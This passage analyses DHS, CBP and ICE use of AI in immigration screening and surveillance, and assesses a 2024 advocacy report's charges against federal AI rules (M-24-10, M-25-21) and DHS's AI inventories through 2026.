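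### Screening and surveillance at CBP and ICE

Journalists had already written about several tools in the report's appendix. *The New York Times* exposed the face-search company Clearview AI in 2020. In 2023, Motherboard reported on CBP's use of the social media tool Babel X, and 404 Media reported on ICE's use of a similar product from Giant Oak. News outlets had also covered the border towers and the problems with the CBP One app.

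CBP's Automated Targeting System combines watch lists, airline and border-crossing records, social media and commercial data to flag travellers as "high risk". Mao and colleagues warn that these travellers can be inspected more closely, refused boarding or stripped of their visas, and that nobody outside CBP knows the criteria. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* describes one AI component, which selects passengers based on their travel patterns and past records and passes the results to the wider system. CBP disclosed the risks in a stock paragraph, also used for other tools, which said that it had identified and mitigated the risks.

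At least 200 of the more than 450 surveillance towers at the border use AI, according to the report. On the towers made by Anduril, radar detects movement, a camera turns towards it, and software identifies the object and alerts an agent. DHS puts the range at 1.5 miles for people and 3 miles for vehicles. Mao and colleagues cite research that found a correlation in southern Arizona between surveillance technology, migrants' routes and the places where people died. This is a serious argument against the towers, but it applies to any effective surveillance, whether or not it uses AI.

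The report is less precise about CBP One, the app that asylum seekers had to use to book appointments. It says the app's "liveness detection" verifies identity, but DHS describes this as a check that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photo or mask. CBP matches faces to identities with a separate system, the Traveler Verification Service. The distinction would not have helped people the app failed to recognise, and aid groups said the app often failed to recognise people with dark skin. CBP One closed on 20 January 2025. Shah reports that its successor, CBP Home, also uses facial recognition.

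ICE's RAVEn, a $300 million data platform, links records about people and corrects errors in them. Mao and colleagues feared that it might pick the wrong address from several and send agents to the wrong home. ICE has since added Palantir's ELITE, which also supplies addresses and uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS decided ELITE was not "high-impact" because it produces only address data. That is little reassurance if officers use the addresses to decide which homes to visit.

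Giant Oak's software reportedly gave applicants a red or green light based on what it found online. DHS lists it as retired in 2022, though Shah suspects it is still in use. CBP kept Babel. According to the American Immigration Council, Babel uses AI to translate and analyse travellers' posts and can also spare some people extra screening.

The report objects to ICE's contract with Clearview, which searches a huge collection of photos scraped from the internet. In May 2025, ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that ICE was using the app in the field before finishing its risk assessment or setting up a way for people to appeal.

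## The charge that DHS broke federal AI rules, and what followed

Whether ICE may use an app like Mobile Fortify before assessing its risks depends on federal rules that have changed since *Automating Deportation* came out. Mao and colleagues accused DHS of breaking the Biden administration's version. Most of that charge was premature in June 2024, because the main safeguards did not take effect until December, but the part about the inventory was sound. DHS also later admitted to a gap in its testing that Mao and colleagues had suspected.

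### Where the rules came from

The inventory requirement began with the 2020 executive order, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 in the Advancing American AI Act. As the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) points out, the act requires each agency to "prepare and maintain an inventory" of its AI uses. A president therefore can't abolish the inventory by revoking an executive order. The act also gave DHS 180 days to issue policies on buying and using AI that fully considered privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

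DHS issued its policy in August 2023, more than a month late. In it, the department promised not to use AI to profile people improperly or to enable "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring, surveillance or tracking". It would be hard to prove that DHS broke this promise, because the department could say that any given surveillance was proper.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. To carry it out, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a binding memo to federal agencies in March 2024. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (known as M-24-10), contains nearly all the detailed requirements that *Automating Deportation* accuses DHS of ignoring.

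### What M-24-10 required

The strictest safeguards applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or access to services. OMB also listed uses it presumed to be rights-impacting, including risk assessments related to immigration, asylum or detention, and tracking people's location for immigration purposes. To fall under the presumption, a tool only had to "control or significantly influence" a decision.

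Much of the later argument is about the difference between the two tests. A score might influence thousands of decisions without being a principal basis for any of them. An agency's chief AI officer could remove the presumption for such a tool after a documented risk assessment, and the safeguards would then not apply.

For a tool that qualified, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the risks and the quality of the data. It had to test the tool in realistic conditions and check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups. An office that had not helped develop the tool had to review the results. The agency also had to consult affected communities. Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor it and review it at least once a year. It had to notify people when the AI led to an adverse decision about them, give them a way to contest the result,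 and let them opt out in favour of a human alternative.

Many of these duties had exceptions. The duties to provide notice, appeals and opt-outs were subject to other laws and government guidance, and agencies had to offer appeals and opt-outs only where practicable. They did not have to offer an opt-out from tools used solely to detect fraud, which would probably have exempted Asylum Text Analytics. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this exception in an endnote.

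An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the tool unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant an extension of up to one year if the agency requested it before 15 October. The agency's own chief AI officer could grant a waiver after finding that following a requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need its permission.

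Mao and colleagues wrongly write that Hysen could approve extensions as well as waivers. But their concern about waivers was reasonable, because Hysen was in charge of DHS's AI and could also excuse the department from the rules.

### The alleged violations

The report summarises its charges in six points:

- DHS had published no impact assessments, and its inventory was incomplete and inaccurate.
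- There was no evidence that DHS monitored its tools for errors or civil rights violations.
- DHS had no process for notifying people of adverse AI decisions or correcting mistakes.
- DHS had not disclosed whether it was waiving any of the rules.
- DHS had not consulted affected communities.
- DHS offered no way to opt out.

In June 2024, only the inventory duty was clearly in force. The other safeguards were not due until December, so DHS could not yet have violated them and had little to waive. M-24-10 required agencies to document their impact assessments and be ready to report to OMB, but not to publish the assessments. DHS's own 2023 policy was also in force, but *Automating Deportation* says only that there is "no evidence" of compliance with it.

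Mao and colleagues knew about the deadline and built their recommendations around it. A warning that DHS was likely to miss it would have been accurate, and probably just as useful to their campaign.

The report's other weakness is that it often treats a lack of public evidence as proof that DHS did nothing. That inference is stronger for some duties than for others. An opt-out has to be easy to find, so if researchers who specialise in immigration can't find one, it probably doesn't exist. Immigration lawyers would likely have seen notices if DHS had been sending them, and groups like Mijente would probably have heard about any serious consultation with immigrants. Testing and monitoring happen inside the agency, so outsiders would not necessarily know about them.

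*Automating Deportation* makes three recommendations based on these charges: DHS should stop using AI in immigration enforcement and adjudication by 1 December unless it fixes the violations, Hysen should refuse all waivers, and the Biden administration should step in if DHS still breaks or waives the rules after the deadline. M-24-10 already required DHS to stop using non-compliant tools. Refusing all waivers went further than the memo, which allowed them, including when a safeguard would itself put people's rights at greater risk.

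### Letters, a lawsuit and DHS's replies

In September 2024, Just Futures Law and its allies sent these demands to Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas in an open letter, *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication* (2024). According to Just Futures Law's *Reining in AI Surveillance*, 142 groups signed it. They included the Service Employees International Union, the American Jewish Committee and the United Methodist Church's social policy board.

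The letter is mostly more careful than the report. It argues that DHS "appears to violate" federal policy and asks the department to stop only the tools that do not comply. But it also says CBP's surveillance towers contradict a DHS promise not to use AI for "surveillance, or tracking of individuals". That quotation leaves out the word "improper", which makes the promise seem far stronger than it was.

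The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the report a "bombshell" and argued that DHS should not use AI tools until it had addressed the concerns. EFF had signed the letter, so its praise is not an independent assessment of the research.

On 3 October, Just Futures Law and Mijente sued again under FOIA, joined by Pangea Legal Services, an immigration legal group. Kreighbaum (2024), in *Immigrant Groups Sue DHS for Artificial Intelligence Disclosures*, reported that they wanted a federal court in Washington to speed up the search for and release of records on AI across DHS. The complaint repeated the charge that applicants received no notice or redress, though M-24-10 would not require either for another two months. Law360's *Pangea Legal Services et al v. USCIS et al* (2024) lists the case (No. 1:24-cv-02809) but no outcome, and it is unclear whether the groups have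 received any records.

DHS replied to the general charge that autumn. In his October letter to Just Futures Law, Hysen acknowledged that officials could waive the safeguards for certain uses, as Parvini and colleagues reported. DHS also said that AI was never the "sole basis" for acting against someone. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because the test in M-24-10 was whether AI was *a principal* basis. If an officer looks at a file for two minutes and then follows the score, the score is not the only basis for the decision, but it could still be the main one.

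In November, 106 organisations wrote to OMB. They asked it to make DHS shut down non-compliant systems and to refuse extensions, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), which joined the letter. An OMB spokesperson told the Associated Press that agencies had to comply by 1 December and that the government would disclose any extensions or waivers that month.

Thirteen members of the House of Representatives, led by Raúl Grijalva, sent Mayorkas, Hysen and OMB's director a similar letter on 19 December. The letter relied heavily on the report, and some of its questions were out of date because DHS had published a new inventory three days earlier. But it also asked how often immigration officers reject an AI tool's assessment, which would be better evidence of whether human review works than any of DHS's assurances.

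### The December 2024 inventory

In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024) announced that the new inventory contained 158 active uses, compared with 67 uses of any kind in the 2023 edition. The real growth is hard to work out because the 2023 list included ideas that DHS never put into practice and some technology that was not AI, while the 2024 list merged similar tools into single entries. The 2024 list also covered sensitive uses that DHS had previously left out. DHS increased the number of details it recorded for each tool from 17 to 54.

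Hysen identified 39 uses that affected rights or safety, of which 29 were in operation. He reported that 24 of those 29 met the safeguards and that OMB had granted extensions for the other five. He had issued no waivers, so the main problem with the rules that Automating Deportation warned of did not occur, at least formally.

The extensions still support some of the report's criticism. Two were for Babel and Fivecast ONYX, which CBP uses to search social media and other public sources for information on people who have already drawn officers' attention. The others were for a translation app, a body scanner, and a tool that extracts faces from video. DHS needed the extra time to get more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring, so it apparently lacked some of this information about tools its staff were already using.

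The review of the Hurricane Score supports the report more directly. Mao and colleagues had suspected that DHS was not checking its tools for bias, and in this case they were largely right. Hysen wrote that ICE had not been testing the algorithm sufficiently for bias, although it had been using the score since 2019. His team and ICE then ran new tests and found that its accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. He gave no figures, and "accuracy" could mean several things, some of which would hide a difference in false alarms between groups.

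Hysen concluded that the score now complied with every requirement, even though the people it ranks cannot appeal. The absence of waivers is less impressive because M-24-10 had so many exceptions that DHS could leave out a safeguard and still count the tool as compliant.

DHS also decided that 27 uses on OMB's presumed list did not need the safeguards. One was the AI in CBP's surveillance towers, which detects whether an object is a person. Hysen reasoned that agents look at every alert before acting, so the AI is not a principal basis for what they do. This is fairly persuasive, since an agent can see from the image whether the software has made a mistake. But he applied a looser test to the Hurricane Score, classifying it as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions. The towers might have qualified under that test too. He still ordered CBP to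 apply the safeguards to the towers by February 2025, citing public interest.

DHS kept the RCA off the inventory. Hysen found that it only automates rules that people wrote, and M-24-10 excluded such systems from its definition of AI. That reading seems correct, so the charge of breaking M-24-10 fails for the RCA. The exclusion also shows a limit of regulating AI as a category, because the evidence that ICE altered a tool to detain more people is stronger for the RCA than for any other tool in the report.

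### Just Futures Law's assessment

Shah published five findings about the new inventory in April 2025. DHS had disclosed almost 200 uses of AI, and CBP had the most, nearly all of them at the border. DHS had approved or extended powerful tools despite finding that they affected people's rights. Shah also found that the inventory was still "scattered, misleading, and incomplete" and that DHS had bought most of its AI from companies instead of building it.

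The first figure is consistent with Hysen's count of 158. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* counts 198 known uses, and the higher numbers probably include inactive tools that DHS kept on the list.

Shah overstates the case by presenting the approvals as contrary to Biden's executive order. M-24-10 allowed agencies to use rights-impacting AI if they followed the safeguards, and it allowed OMB to grant extensions. Shah also objects that DHS certified its own compliance, but the memo let an agency use one of its own offices as the independent reviewer. These objections are good criticisms of the rules but much weaker evidence that DHS broke them.

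The complaint about gaps in the inventory is stronger. Shah found blank fields and contract numbers that matched no contract, so outsiders often could not tell which company had made a tool. DHS's inspector general also criticised the department's reporting in February 2025. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the inspector general found that DHS had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. That finding is the best independent support for the report's charge that the inventory was incomplete.

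Shah argues that pressure from civil rights groups ended some programmes and prompted DHS to review its inventory. Hysen says that DHS re-examined every use of AI during 2024 to comply with M-24-10, and that its AI governance board had ordered fuller disclosure early that year, before the report came out. DHS would have had to do most of this even without a campaign. The M-24-10 deadline could also explain why DHS shut tools down, and at least one of the USCIS projects had ended before going into operation.

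The campaign probably affected what DHS explained to the public. Hysen discussed the Hurricane Score and the RCA at length because of "significant public interest", and they were the two ICE tools that *Automating Deportation* had singled out. He gave the same reason for his order on the towers. There is no comparable evidence that pressure ended a particular programme.

### The 2025 rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but this did not immediately cancel M-24-10. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, and a second order began a review of those policies. In March, a coalition led by the ACLU urged the administration to keep the safeguards, arguing that federal statutes required some of them.

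In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The regulated category is now called "high-impact" AI, but the test is still whether a tool's output is a principal basis for a significant decision, and immigration risk assessments are still presumed to qualify. Agencies must test these tools before deployment, write impact assessments, monitor performance, train staff and provide human oversight. They must also offer appeals "when appropriate" and stop using tools that do not comply.

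The new memo dropped the duty to notify people of adverse AI decisions and the general right to opt out, so two of the report's complaints no longer correspond to any rule in it. OMB also removed the separate requirement to check whether a tool performs worse for some demographic groups, although agencies must still monitor for violations of civil rights law. It replaced consultation of affected communities with an option for users and the public to submit feedback.

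Exempting a tool also became easier. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer had to make that decision personally, after a documented risk assessment. Now another official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The presumption now covers only tools that serve as a principal basis for a decision, and no longer those that significantly influence one.

OMB also set a new deadline when it replaced M-24-10's safeguards, which had been binding for only about four months. Agencies then had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the new ones. ICE began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, early in that period. The new memo requires an impact assessment "before deploying" a high-impact tool, so ICE arguably broke the rules by starting without one. But DHS could point to the 2026 deadline, much as it could have pointed to a future deadline when *Automating Deportation* appeared.

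### The inventories of 2026

DHS published its next full inventory in January 2026. Nextgov counted 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement. CBP had 83 uses in all and ICE had 51, nearly twice as many as in 2024. FedScoop counted only active uses and sorted them by DHS's classification, which allows a rough comparison with December 2024.

| | December 2024 (Hysen) | January 2026 (FedScoop) |
|---|---|---|
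| Active uses | 158 | 205 |
| Uses that DHS placed under the safeguards | 39 | 51 |
| Uses on the presumed list that DHS exempted | 27 | 46 |

Exemptions grew faster than the number of tools under the safeguards. DHS exempted about 41% of the uses in the bottom two rows in 2024 and about 47% in 2026. The rules changed in between, so the increase doesn't prove that DHS was applying them more loosely. In most cases, DHS argued that the tool only supported a decision and was not a principal basis for it. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classifications "jarring to see".

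The April 2026 deadline passed before DHS had published complete information about its safeguards. In July it posted an update that filled in most of the gaps for its more than 50 high-impact tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that studies technology policy, asked what had happened with these tools between April and July. DHS may have had the safeguards in place on time and published the details late. If the safeguards were not in place, OMB's rules required DHS to stop using the tools in the meantime.

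The update also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. FedScoop found other changes that reduced what the public could see. CBP stopped classifying an identity app for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. ICE reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and temporary, but ICE did not explain why this one qualified.
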